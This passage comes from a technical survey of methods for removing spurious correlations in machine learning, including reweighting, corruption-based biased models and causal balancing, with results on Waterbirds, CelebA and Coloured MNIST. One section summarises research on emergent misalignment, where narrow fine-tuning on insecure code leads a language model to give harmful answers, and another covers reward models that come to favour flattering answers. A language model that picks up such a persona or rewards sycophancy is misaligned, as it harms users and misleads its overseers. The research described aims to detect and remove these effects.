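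A positive γ isn't always enough, because γ measures only the largest gap and some nuisance features may not vary at all. Zhou and colleagues prove that one condition is sufficient in almost all cases of this model, but it requires more environments than nuisance dimensions. Their standard simulation doesn't meet this condition, because it has 16 nuisance dimensions and four environments. Recovery there instead relies on each measured feature being either core or nuisance, never a mixture.

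If the environments vary enough in every nuisance direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the total number of dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and m the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data required. In the simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%.

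Computing time can also be a limit. In the simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method to reach a given accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, if a certain sparse search problem is hard, there are datasets on which exhaustive search succeeds with a manageable number of samples but no efficient algorithm does. This is a worst-case result about constructed data and doesn't show that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.

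On Coloured MNIST with γ = 0.4, IRM was 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on grey images when both had 500 examples, and 2 points less accurate with 2,000. The evidence that diversity itself helps on image data is weaker. With 2,000 examples, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM, which doesn't use environments, improved from 54% to 76%, so IRM's lead hardly changed. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the shared spurious correlation also fell from 0.9 to 0 between the low- and high-diversity settings, which could explain the better results by itself.

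### Assuming that the nuisance is surprising

A pretrained model is another source of outside information, because it has already learned from a much broader dataset. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) use this information in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* to study what goes wrong when a language model is fine-tuned on a narrow task. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They treat the insecure code as the task and the malicious persona behind the examples as the spurious factor.

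The main assumption is that "spurious means surprising". If the pretrained model assigns low probability to the persona appearing with the task, the persona should change the model's weights more than the task does. Two further assumptions are that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example and that the task spreads its effect over many directions. The direction in which the weights change most should then correspond to the persona.

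For a persona whose average effect on the weights has size a, and a task whose average effect has size b spread over r directions, the match between the strongest direction and the persona is at least

1 − 2b/(a√r) − sampling error,

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's effect is twice as large as the task's and the task covers 16 directions, the bound is 0.75 before sampling error. If the effects are equal and the task covers four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Only the sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

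The assumption fails if the pretrained model has already learned the spurious association. For example, a model trained on ordinary photographs would already associate cows with grass. The assumption can also fail if the task is new to the model, because the largest change may then come from learning the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

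GRASP trains the model once to find the strongest direction in each weight matrix, then restarts from the pretrained model and blocks changes in those directions. It does not reweight any examples. On the insecure-code task, misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0% (excluding incoherent answers), while the rate of insecure code fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. On a bad-medical-advice task, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%.

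Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a model on financial advice from Reddit, most of it from right-leaning posts. The average score for right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary training and to 0.397 with GRASP. These results support the method, but the researchers chose all three datasets because the assumptions were plausible in those settings. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often the assumptions hold elsewhere.

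### Surrogates and disagreement between labellers

*Reward models* learn to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use their scores to train language models. A reward model can learn to favour long answers or answers that agree with the user, even if people would not prefer those answers for their content. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two results about when the core factors behind a preference can be recovered.

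According to one result, the core factors can be recovered as a group, although not necessarily one by one, by using a *surrogate*. This is a recorded variable, such as response length, that represents the spurious attribute. The result assumes that the text exactly determines the hidden factors and that the core factors are independent of the surrogate. The surrogate must also take at least two values and affect the spurious factors strongly enough to distinguish them from the core ones.

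This is closer to using a known nuisance than to identifying one from inputs and labels alone. The independence condition is also hard to meet. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird's features are correlated with the background, so the theorem would not apply directly. If longer answers really are better on average, the method may treat part of their quality as spurious.

The other result requires no surrogate, but it does require preferences from several people. It assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and that these weights vary enough between people. The factors that everyone uses can then be recovered. For example, if one person relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. These are the core factors only if every person uses all the core factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. If all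 the labellers prefer longer answers, length will be mistaken for a core factor.

Ng and colleagues tested only the method that uses a surrogate. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that it usually accompanied correct answers, then varied this correlation at test time. The lowest accuracy was 63% for their model, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a similar test with shoe reviews, where a review's topic was correlated with whether it was positive, the figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. The method avoided the ordinary model's large failures, but its worst results were only 11 to 14 percentage points better than random scoring.

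## How is the nuisance separated from the label in a learned representation?

Without nuisance labels, a method needs a learned representation that encodes the nuisance and as little as possible of the core features. An ordinary network learns both, because both predict the label in the training data. The methods below try to keep the core features out of the representation, either by altering the images or by limiting what the network can learn from them.

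### What happens when the features are wrong

Features can fail by missing the nuisance. If they were pure noise, p(y|features) would equal p(y), so every weight would be 1 and the correlation would stay intact. A similar failure occurs when the features capture only one of several nuisances. *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with handwritten digits on two-coloured backgrounds. In training, the left colour matched the digit in 99% of the images and the right colour in 95%. The biased model in the learning-from-failure method followed the left colour and ignored the right one, so it was still correct on 98.8% of the test images where only the right colour broke the pattern. The final classifier avoided the left colour but relied on the right one, and its accuracy on those images was 4.7%.

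Learned features meant to capture the nuisance can also encode core features, a problem known as leakage. In the extreme case, the learned features determine the label, so overlap fails and no weights can balance the data.

Partial leakage is harder to notice and can do more damage. In the example of 1,000 images, suppose the features record the background exactly, along with the prediction of the shape rule, which is right 85% of the time. Overlap holds, so balancing weights exist. But these weights make the label independent of all the features, including the shape, so the shape rule then scores 50%, just like the background rule. This can be worse than ordinary training, which is what we get when the features miss the nuisance. The largest weights go to images whose background and shape both suggest the wrong label. For example, a landbird on water with the shape of a waterbird gets a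 weight of 26. There are about 15 such images, including waterbirds on land that look like landbirds, and they carry 39% of the total weight.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove a bound that covers both kinds of failure. Let T be whatever replaces the nuisance z, and define

ε² = E[(p(y|T) − p(y|z))²] and m² = E[1/p(y|T)²],

with both averages taken under the nuisance-randomised distribution. The distribution we get by weighting with T then differs from the nuisance-randomised distribution by at most mε. The difference here is the sum of absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2.

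The earlier stand-in, which identified the background correctly in 90% of the images, has an ε of 0.24 and an m of about 4.0. The bound is therefore about 0.97, while the actual difference is 0.49. m grows when p(y|T) is small for some images, so the same error in T can do more harm when the correlation is strong.

Nobody can calculate ε without nuisance labels. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about why its features should follow the nuisance.

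### Corrupting the core features

Puli, Joshi and colleagues assume we know something about the core features, even if we know nothing about the nuisance. They alter each input to destroy its core features and train a biased model to predict the label from what remains. If this model does better than chance, it must be using the nuisance.

A *semantic corruption* alters the input so that, once we know the nuisance, the corrupted input tells us nothing more about the core features under any distribution in the family. Replacing every image with noise would satisfy this definition, so a useful corruption must also preserve the nuisance. If the nuisance adds no information about the label beyond the corrupted input, then ε is zero and the weights are exact.

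A small example shows that both conditions can hold. Each input is a list of three numbers, two equal to z and one equal to −z. The label is the position of −z, and z is the nuisance. Randomly shuffling the list removes the information about the original position, which is the core feature. The product of the three numbers is still −z³, so we can recover z exactly.

Real images and sentences require rougher corruptions, and each has its own assumption:

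| Corruption | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling | Cut the image into small squares and rearrange them | The class depends on overall shape and the nuisance on local detail |
| Centre masking | Blank out a square in the middle | The object is in the middle and the nuisance extends beyond it |
| Frequency filtering | Remove gradual changes in brightness | The object consists of broad, even areas and the nuisance of finer detail |
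| Intensity filtering | Set the brightest pixels to zero | The object is bright and the nuisance is not |
| Word shuffling | Rearrange words or short runs of words | The class depends on word order and the nuisance does not |
| Premise removal | Delete the first of two sentences | The class depends on both sentences and the nuisance only on the second |

NuRD used centre masking on chest X-rays, keeping only the border. On Waterbirds, its selected mask covered 196 of the image's 224 pixels in each direction, leaving a border 14 pixels wide.

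Puli and colleagues tested the corruptions by using them in place of the known nuisance in NuRD's reweighting step. On a version of Waterbirds with the correlation reversed at test time, ERM scored 68.0%. Patch shuffling and centre masking both scored 86.9%, which is close to the result with the true background. Random cropping, which isn't designed to remove core features, scored 73.7%.

Random cropping was more harmful when the task was to detect an abnormally sized heart in chest X-rays. It scored 59.9%, compared with 65.3% for ERM and 78.7% for centre masking. Leakage is probably the reason, since a crop can contain the whole heart.

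Corruptions also improved *Just Train Twice*, which normally uses an ordinary network as its biased model. Training that model on images with shuffled patches raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.5% to 89.0%, and shuffling words raised it on MultiNLI from 71.3% to 74.3%. The gains suggest that the ordinary biased model had learned some core features. These runs still used group labels for validation.

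In one experiment, a corruption helped less when it destroyed the nuisance that the biased model was meant to detect. Puli and colleagues used a biased model to reweight training examples, then tested the resulting classifier on HANS, a test set for detecting models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by how many words they share. The classifier scored 68.4% when the biased model was trained on inputs with shuffled words and 65.2% when it was trained on inputs without the premise (the first sentence), compared with 63.6% for standard training (ERM). Without the premise, the biased model can't tell which words the two sentences share, so it misses this nuisance.

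Patch shuffling has a similar weakness if the nuisance is an object. If dogs often appear beside cows, shuffling the patches breaks up the dog as well as the cow. It may also leave small core features, such as a bird's beak, intact. So we need some idea of how the core features differ from the nuisance in size, position or brightness.

### How minority examples contaminate a biased model

Other methods train the biased model on the original images. They rely on the nuisance being easy to learn, but even a few minority examples can teach the model core features. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares these examples to label noise. For a model meant to learn "water means waterbird", a landbird on water is a mislabelled example. To fit that example, the model must use something other than the background.

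Learning from failure uses a modified loss, (1 − p^q)/q, intended to prevent this, where p is the probability the biased model gives to the true label. This multiplies the usual training signal from each example by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. Training therefore concentrates on examples the model already fits well, which are mostly majority examples. But minority examples keep some influence, and it grows as the model starts to fit them.

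The contamination then affects the weights. Learning from failure gives each example the weight

L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is its loss under the biased model and L_D its loss under the main classifier. Suppose the main classifier is undecided and gives every true label a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives a majority example a probability of 0.95 and a minority example 0.1, their weights are 0.07 and 0.77. If contamination raises the second probability to 0.6, the minority example's weight falls to 0.42. Its advantage over the majority example drops from about 11 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

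Lee and colleagues observed this effect on two datasets in which 1% of the training images were minority examples: Coloured MNIST and face photographs labelled by age, with gender as the nuisance. They compared the usual biased model with one trained on the true nuisance labels. The biased model was more accurate on test data without the correlation, which means it had learned some core features. It also produced a smaller gap between the weights of minority and majority examples.

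They then used the nuisance labels to remove minority examples from the biased model's training set, while the main classifier still trained on all the data. The table gives the main classifier's accuracy on test data without the correlation:

| Majority examples kept | Minority examples kept | Coloured MNIST | Faces | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
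| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing 80% of the minority examples improved accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points. Also removing 80% of the majority examples eliminated most of that gain, because the biased model needs many majority examples to learn the nuisance.

*BiasEnsemble*, proposed by Lee and colleagues, tries to remove the minority examples from the biased model's training set without using nuisance labels. It trains five biased networks from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main training. A network flags an image if it gives the true label a probability below 0.99, and BiasEnsemble removes any image flagged by at least three networks. The biased model then trains on the remaining images while the main classifier trains on all of them. The biased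 model still processes the removed images during this training, because every image needs a weight.

Several networks help because a nuisance such as gender has many visible signs. Lee and colleagues found that one network relied mainly on lips and another on hairstyle. On Coloured MNIST, a single network kept 84% of the majority examples and 4.6% of the minority ones, while five networks kept nearly all the majority examples and 1.4% of the minority ones.

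With 1% minority examples, BiasEnsemble raised the accuracy of learning from failure from 76.8% to 81.2% on Coloured MNIST, from 69.2% to 75.1% on faces and from 71.7% to 81.5% on dogs and cats. The gain was only about three points on photographs of human actions, where the filter left about half of the minority examples in place. Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached in each run, so these figures are optimistic.

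### Training on part of the data

Zhao and colleagues' *Class-conditional distribution balancing* (CCDB) handles contamination more simply. It trains the biased network on a random part of the training set, then uses it to compute features for every image. It later chooses example weights that make these features similarly distributed in every class.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a network trained on all the data overfits, so the nuisance has less influence on its features. They trained networks on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the data. On Coloured MNIST, the features formed clearer clusters by colour as the share of data fell. On Waterbirds, the clusters by background also became clearer at first but weakened at 10%, probably because too few images remained (about 480). The final classifiers did best with shares of 30% to 50%.

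The best share varies by dataset. The final experiments used 50% for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, 30% for Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 10% for Coloured MNIST.

A random subset contains the same proportion of minority examples as the full set, so splitting the data doesn't strengthen the correlation. But it leaves fewer minority examples from which the network could learn core features. With half of Waterbirds, for example, the network sees about 28 waterbirds on land instead of 56.

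The removal experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some independent support. Keeping 20% of both kinds of example, which amounts to training on a fifth of the data, improved accuracy by 5 to 8 points over using all of it. Removing only minority examples helped far more, so a random split is a weak substitute for knowing which examples to remove.

Splitting the data has another benefit, similar to that of cross-fitting in NuRD. A network trained on 50% of the images can't have memorised the labels of the other half. But CCDB doesn't swap the two halves, so the features of the training images may still reveal their labels.

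CCDB also changes the loss used to train the biased network:

classification loss + λ · (average distance between the features of two images in the same class),

where λ is 0.5 for the artificial datasets and 0.1 for the others. Zhao and colleagues expect this *compactness* term to cluster images that share a background, because the background is what most images in a class have in common. They also want the features to resemble a normal distribution, which the later weighting stage assumes.

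The formula doesn't guarantee that the features separate the nuisance from the label, because the compactness term is smallest when all images in a class have identical features, which would reveal the label. The method therefore depends on the network learning the common background before it learns to give the minority examples the same features as the rest of their class. This apparently happened in the experiments, where adding the term made the features on Waterbirds and Corrupted CIFAR-10 group images less by class and more by background or type of image damage. The term improved final accuracy by up to 16 points on these two datasets but had little effect on CelebA and Coloured MNIST.

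### A linear probe on a self-supervised network

Another way to limit the biased model is to give it too little capacity to fit the exceptions. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) does this with *unsupervised logit adjustment* (uLA). The method first trains a network on images without labels, for example to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. This is called *self-supervised* training. The method then freezes the network and trains a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the network's features. The probe's predictions stand in for the nuisance.

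A network trained fully on the labels can fit even the minority examples. The linear probe learns only a weighted sum of the representation's features for each class, so it is more likely to learn the common pattern and misclassify the exceptions. Because the probe predicts a class label, it can distinguish only as many nuisance values as there are classes. This is enough for datasets in which each class has one typical background or colour.

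uLA then trains the main classifier by *logit adjustment*, which takes the place of explicit weights. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. During training, uLA adds

η · log p(y | probe's prediction)

to the score for label y, where η controls the strength of the adjustment. It estimates p(y | probe's prediction) by comparing the probe's predicted probabilities with the true labels across the training set. At test time it leaves the adjustment out.

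Suppose that η = 1 and that the probe follows the background exactly in the example of 1,000 images. For a bird on land, the adjustment adds log 0.1 (−2.30) to the waterbird score and log 0.9 (−0.11) to the landbird score. If the classifier's own scores are equal, the adjusted probability of the correct label is 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.9 for a waterbird on water. The waterbird on land therefore has a large error and produces a strong training signal, while the waterbird on water produces a weak one.

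The signal from each image is proportional to the probability of the wrong label. The 450 waterbirds on water contribute 450 × 0.1 = 45 units, and the 50 on land contribute 50 × 0.9 = 45. At this point in training, logit adjustment balances the two groups by giving each image on land nine times the signal of each image on water, the same ratio as the weights 5 and 5/9. The signal from one image cannot exceed one unit, while the weight p(y)/p(y|z) has no upper limit.

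Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that logit adjustment with the true nuisance maximises a lower bound on the average accuracy across groups, if the model is flexible enough. The proof doesn't cover replacing the true nuisance with the probe's predictions. If the probe predicted every training label correctly and with full confidence, the adjustment alone would give the correct label for every training example, and the main classifier would have nothing left to learn.

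On CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the probe worked nearly as well as the true nuisance, which suggests that it had captured the nuisance. But final accuracy depended on the type of self-supervised training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples, three types led to accuracies of 62.5%, 59.7% and 50.1%, compared with 25.8% for ERM.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested uLA where overlap fails. The task was to recognise the shape of an object held by a robot arm, and each shape appeared in only some of the colours in training. When half of the shape-colour combinations were missing, uLA scored 80.5%, ERM 47.7% and group DRO 46.0%. The probe contributed little to this improvement. There was a large gap between the scores obtained with its predictions and with the true colours, and the researchers attribute the improvement over the other methods to self-supervised pretraining.

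The probe can detect a nuisance only if the frozen features encode it. Park and colleagues left some datasets out of their self-supervised experiments because the features were already insensitive to the nuisance. Such features may work well for the main classifier, but they can't provide a proxy for the nuisance.

### Making the features redundant

Park and colleagues therefore change the self-supervised training itself so that it favours the nuisance. They noticed that stronger spurious correlations led networks to learn less varied features. They measure variety by the *effective rank*,

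ρ = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of direction i in the total size of the features, computed from the singular values of the feature matrix. If four directions have equal shares, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction accounts for everything, ρ is zero.

On Coloured MNIST, the effective rank fell as the share of majority examples rose. Park and colleagues then tested whether forcing the rank down would make a network more biased. They added a *rank loss* to training, equal to minus the sum of the squared correlations between every pair of features. Minimising it makes the features repeat one another, so the network can keep little distinct information. They assumed the network would keep the nuisance and lose the more complex core features. The rank loss uses no labels, so it also works in self-supervised training.

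The full method, *DeFund*, trains one encoder with the rank loss and another without it. It fits a linear classifier to the first encoder's features and treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as minority examples. It then gives those examples more weight when training a classifier on the second encoder.

The table shows how well a biased model's errors identify minority examples. Precision is the share of errors that are minority examples, and recall is the share of all minority examples that are among the errors. The first three rows are for networks trained with labels, and the last three are for self-supervised encoders.

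| Dataset | Precision without rank loss | Precision with rank loss | Recall without rank loss | Recall with rank loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 85.6% | 98.8% | 19.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 71.4% | 0.06% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds | 37.8% | 54.8% | 11.7% | 55.0% |
| Faces (gender, with age as nuisance) | 68.3% | 68.7% | 44.6% | 75.9% |
| Faces (race, with gender as nuisance) | 33.4% | 30.0% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
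| CelebA (make-up, with gender as nuisance) | 52.3% | 55.3% | 28.2% | 32.5% |

The rank loss helped a lot when training used labels. The self-supervised results are less consistent, and on CelebA the errors still included only a third of the minority examples.

The rank loss also helped with the two-coloured backgrounds. On images where only the right colour broke the pattern, the biased model's accuracy fell to 41.6%, which shows it was now using both colours. DeFund's final classifier scored 97.0% on these images, but only 18.3% when both colours broke the pattern.

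To see what the features contained, Park and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct Coloured MNIST images from them. For minority examples, the decoder recovered both the colour and the digit from ordinary biased features. When the features were trained with the rank loss, the reconstructed digit was blurred and often changed to the one usually paired with the colour. Park and colleagues describe these features as entangling the nuisance with the core features. The method makes the nuisance dominate the features without isolating it.

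Another option is to omit the biased encoder and give more weight to the main model's own errors. When the label was gender and the nuisance was age, this raised accuracy on minority examples from 36.4% to 53.0%, and using the biased encoder raised it further to 59.5%. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 50.1% and then to 58.4%, so most of the gain came from the biased encoder. These figures are probably too high, because Park and colleagues chose the reported models by their accuracy on minority test examples.

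### Learning what the label leaves unexplained

*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) separates the nuisance from the label by giving the label to the network. The method assumes that the label y and a hidden nuisance z together produce each image and that, as in NuRD, the relationship between y and z varies between environments. The training data must record which environment each image came from, but not the value of its nuisance.

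One method learns z with a *variational autoencoder*. An encoder network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from z and the label. Because the decoder already has the label, z only needs to describe what the label doesn't, such as a digit's colour. A penalty keeps z close to a simple distribution that depends on the label and the environment.

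Wang and colleagues assume that the label is not a function of z and that overlap holds. They also prove that the method can identify z if there are enough environments and labels. Suppose z has n dimensions, and k numbers describe the distribution of each dimension. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, k is 2. The theorem requires

(number of labels) × (number of training environments) > nk,

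and the distribution of z must vary enough between these combinations. A perfect fit to the data then determines z up to a linear transformation of the quantities that describe it. With two labels, two environments and k = 2, we can identify only one dimension. Ten labels would allow nine.

The method uses z to calculate p(y|z), which statisticians call the *propensity score*, in each environment. It then builds each training batch by matching images with others that have different labels but nearly the same score. With ten classes and perfect matches, each image would get nine partners, and the nuisance would carry no information about the label in that batch. Real matches are imperfect, and using more partners per image means accepting worse matches.

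Wang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose usual colours mostly changed at test time. A classifier that ignored colour could reach at most 75% accuracy. Balanced batches raised the accuracy of ERM from 14.3% to 69.8% with ten classes, but only from 10.0% to 37.6% with two, which is still worse than guessing. This is consistent with the theorem, since both versions had two training environments but the two-class version had far fewer combinations of label and environment.

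They also used DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that holds out each environment in turn for testing. Average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.2%, but most of the gain came from Coloured MNIST. The average gain on the other six datasets was about half a point. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.1% on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources. VLCS has five classes and three training environments at a time, so with k = 2 the theorem allows at most seven dimensions. Wang and colleagues think this is too few to describe how realistic photographs differ.

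## How are weights computed from learned features?

Once a network has learned features that track the nuisance, each training image still needs a weight. If the nuisance is recorded, such as the image's background, the weight is p(y)/p(y|z), where y is the label and z is the nuisance. Learned features, like the borders of X-rays, rarely repeat exactly, so we cannot find p(y|z) by counting how often each label occurs with each value of z.

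Researchers have proposed several rules, which differ in what they treat as rare: an unusual image, a label that the nuisance makes unlikely, a combination of features that seldom occur together, or an image whose features are uncommon in its own class but common in other classes. The example of 1,000 images is a useful test of these rules because we know each minority image should get nine times the weight of a majority image.

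### Unusual images

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019) give more weight to images with unusual features. Their *debiasing variational autoencoder* combines a face detector with the kind of autoencoder that Wang and colleagues use. Its k latent variables come to represent properties such as skin tone, hair and head direction.

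In each pass through the data, the method makes a histogram of every latent variable. It then draws image x for training with probability proportional to

∏ᵢ 1 / (Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ(x)) + α),

where Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ(x)) is the frequency of the histogram bin that contains the image's value of latent variable i. A small α gives rare images much more weight, and a very large α amounts to ordinary sampling.

Using a separate histogram for each variable avoids estimating a density in many dimensions, but it discards which values occur together. Suppose one latent variable records the background in the 1,000 images and another records the type of bird. Half the images show water and half show waterbirds, so both histograms are flat. Every image therefore gets the same weight, and the spurious correlation remains. A joint histogram would show that some combinations of background and bird type occur 450 times and others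 50.

The rule works if we make separate histograms for each class. Among waterbirds, 90% are on water and 10% on land, so with α = 0 a waterbird on land gets nine times the weight of one on water. With α = 0.1 the ratio falls to 5. If two latent variables both encode the background, the product counts it twice, and the ratio at α = 0 rises to 81.

Amini and colleagues in effect use the within-class version, because they apply the correction only to faces. For images without a face, they train the encoder only on classification, not on reconstruction. They trained on faces from CelebA and non-human objects from ImageNet, then tested on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries. With the strongest correction, average accuracy rose from 95.1% to 97.4%, and the variance in accuracy across four groups defined by skin tone and gender fell from 28.8 to 9.4.

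This is evidence about under-represented faces rather than shortcuts, because the training set had few dark-skinned men but skin tone was not a proxy for the label. The rule also gives more weight to images that are unusual for any reason. The faces with the highest sampling probabilities had hats, glasses, tilted heads and shadows as well as darker skin. When the aim is to remove one spurious correlation, much of this extra weight goes to unrelated properties.

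### Unexpected labels

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each example by 1/p(y|z), so an image gets a larger weight if its label is less likely given its nuisance. For the 1,000 images, the weights are 10/9 and 10, which have the required ratio of nine.

The weight 1/p(y|z) differs from the earlier formula only by omitting p(y). The omission matters when the classes differ in size, because 1/p(y|z) gives every label the same total weight on each background. In the real Waterbirds training set, waterbirds would make up half the total weight instead of 23%. The rule corrects class imbalance too, although Do and colleagues set out to correct only the correlation.

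They also consider weighting by 1/p(z|y), the within-class version of Amini and colleagues' rule. This would require modeling how the nuisance varies within each class, which they consider hard to estimate accurately.

In the causal interpretation by Do and colleagues, the core features are the treatment, the label is the outcome and the nuisance is a confounder, a variable that distorts the apparent effect of the treatment. Dividing by p(y|z) then corresponds to inverse propensity weighting, a standard way to correct for a confounder. Minimising the weighted loss also minimises an upper bound on the loss under an intervention that sets the core features. Like the other arguments, this one requires overlap.

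Without nuisance labels, Do and colleagues estimate p(y|z) using a biased classifier, which they train with the same modified loss as learning from failure. The weight is

min(1 / p_B(y|x), γ),

where p_B(y|x) is the probability the biased classifier gives to the true label. The cap γ keeps the weight finite when this probability is close to zero.

The estimate is good only if the biased classifier has learned the nuisance and little else. Do and colleagues varied this classifier's training from 2 to 80 epochs on Coloured MNIST with 1% minority examples. Shorter training generally made the final classifier more accurate on minority examples, because the biased classifier had less time to learn the digits. They warn that with fewer than ten epochs, it may not learn even the colours.

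They also tested caps from 50 to one million on Coloured MNIST with 0.5% minority examples. They reason that minority examples need about 200 times the weight of majority examples (0.995/0.005). A cap of 200 gave the best accuracy on minority test images, which they present as support for the theory.

The ratio of 200 gives majority and minority examples equal total weight, so the colour would still identify the digit half the time. With ten digits, it would do so only 10% of the time if colour and digit were independent. If the minority images are spread evenly over the nine other colours, 1/p(y|z) is about 1,800 for a minority image and 1 for a majority image. The experiment therefore favours a much weaker correction than the formula prescribes.

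Large weights also make training difficult. Do and colleagues rescale the weights to a maximum of 10, so with γ = 200 a majority image can have a weight as low as 0.05. Most images then have almost no effect on the network. To avoid this, the researchers start with equal weights and gradually move to the final ones.

Another option is to sample images with probability proportional to their weights and leave the loss unchanged. The two approaches have the same expected loss, but Do and colleagues got better results from weighting the loss, perhaps because sampling repeats the same few minority images. Zhao and colleagues use sampling in CCDB, their class-conditional distribution balancing method, and found that it worked better there than weighting the loss.

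A more basic limitation is that weights based on a prediction and a label may be unable to balance the groups. Qiu and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training a small network to turn an ERM model's predicted probabilities and the true label into a weight. Even though they used group labels to push each of the four groups towards a quarter of the total weight, the groups' shares did not converge to a quarter.

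If weights depend only on the predicted probability, two blond people with the same prediction must get the same weight. The weights therefore can't fully separate blond men from blond women when their predictions overlap. A good biased classifier might do better than the ERM model in this test, which had not been trained to follow the nuisance. The other option is to compute weights from the whole representation.

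### Unusual combinations of features

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) presents StableNet, which computes weights from the whole representation and ignores the label. If most dogs in the training data are in water, features of dogs and features of water occur together. StableNet cannot identify which features belong to the dog, so it searches for weights that make every pair of features independent.

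Removing ordinary correlation would not be enough. If a feature A is distributed symmetrically around zero, A and A² have zero correlation, even though one determines the other. StableNet therefore applies random functions to the features before comparing them. These functions, called *random Fourier features*, have the form

h(a) = √2 cos(ωa + φ),

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. For each pair of features, StableNet draws five functions per feature, calculates the covariance for all 25 combinations and adds up the squares. A total close to zero suggests that the two features are independent.

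The weights minimise the sum of these totals over all pairs of features. They cannot be negative, and they must add up to the number of images. Training alternates between updating the network with the current weights and updating the weights with the network's new features.

Computing the weights is a large optimisation problem because a network with 512 features has 130,816 pairs of features, and the weights should in principle take every training image into account. StableNet reduces the computation by storing a few batches of features and weights that summarise earlier images. It combines the current batch with the stored ones, optimises only the current batch's weights, and then blends the current batch's features and weights into the stored ones as a running average.

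If one feature represents the bird and another the background, the nine-to-one weights make the two independent, as required. Zhao and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that deep networks seldom learn such cleanly separated features. In their example, the features are already uncorrelated, but each mixes the core feature with the nuisance.

We can construct a similar case from the 1,000 images. Let s be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Suppose the network has learned the two features s + b and s − b. For a majority image, s and b are equal, so the first feature is +2 or −2 and the second is 0. For a minority image, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. These features have zero correlation before weighting, so a method that removes only linear correlation would leave all the weights equal.

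Random functions can detect that one of the two features is zero in every image, but removing this dependence requires the wrong weights. Suppose minority images have a share m of the total weight, and the weight within both the minority and the majority is split equally between the two labels. The weighted covariance between any function of the first feature and any function of the second is then proportional to m(1 − m), which is largest at m = 1/2, the share we want. Starting from m = 0.1, a method that reduces the covariance would give minority images even less weight. StableNet's formula applies the weight to each function before multiplying them, so its exact values differ, but independence is still the wrong target for these features.

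Even with clean features, StableNet may remove more correlations than necessary. A duck's bill shape and webbed feet are both core features, and a classifier can reasonably rely on them appearing together. Making all pairs of features independent removes that correlation too.

### Features that are uncommon in their class

CCDB uses the label again. It takes features from a biased network trained on part of the data and treats them as the nuisance z. The aim is to make the label as hard as possible to predict from these features, which means maximising the conditional entropy H(y|z). Zhao and colleagues split the negative of this quantity into two terms:

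−H(y|z) = I(z; y) − H(y)

= Σ p(y) · KL[p(z|y) ‖ p(z)] + Σ p(y) · log p(y).

The first term is the mutual information between features and label. It measures how much the features' distribution in each class differs from their distribution in the whole dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over the classes. The second term is lowest when all classes are equally common.

For the 1,000 images, the label entropy H(y) is 0.69, already the maximum for two classes, and the mutual information between the label y and the background z is 0.37. The nine-to-one weights reduce the mutual information to zero and raise H(y|z) from 0.33 to 0.69.

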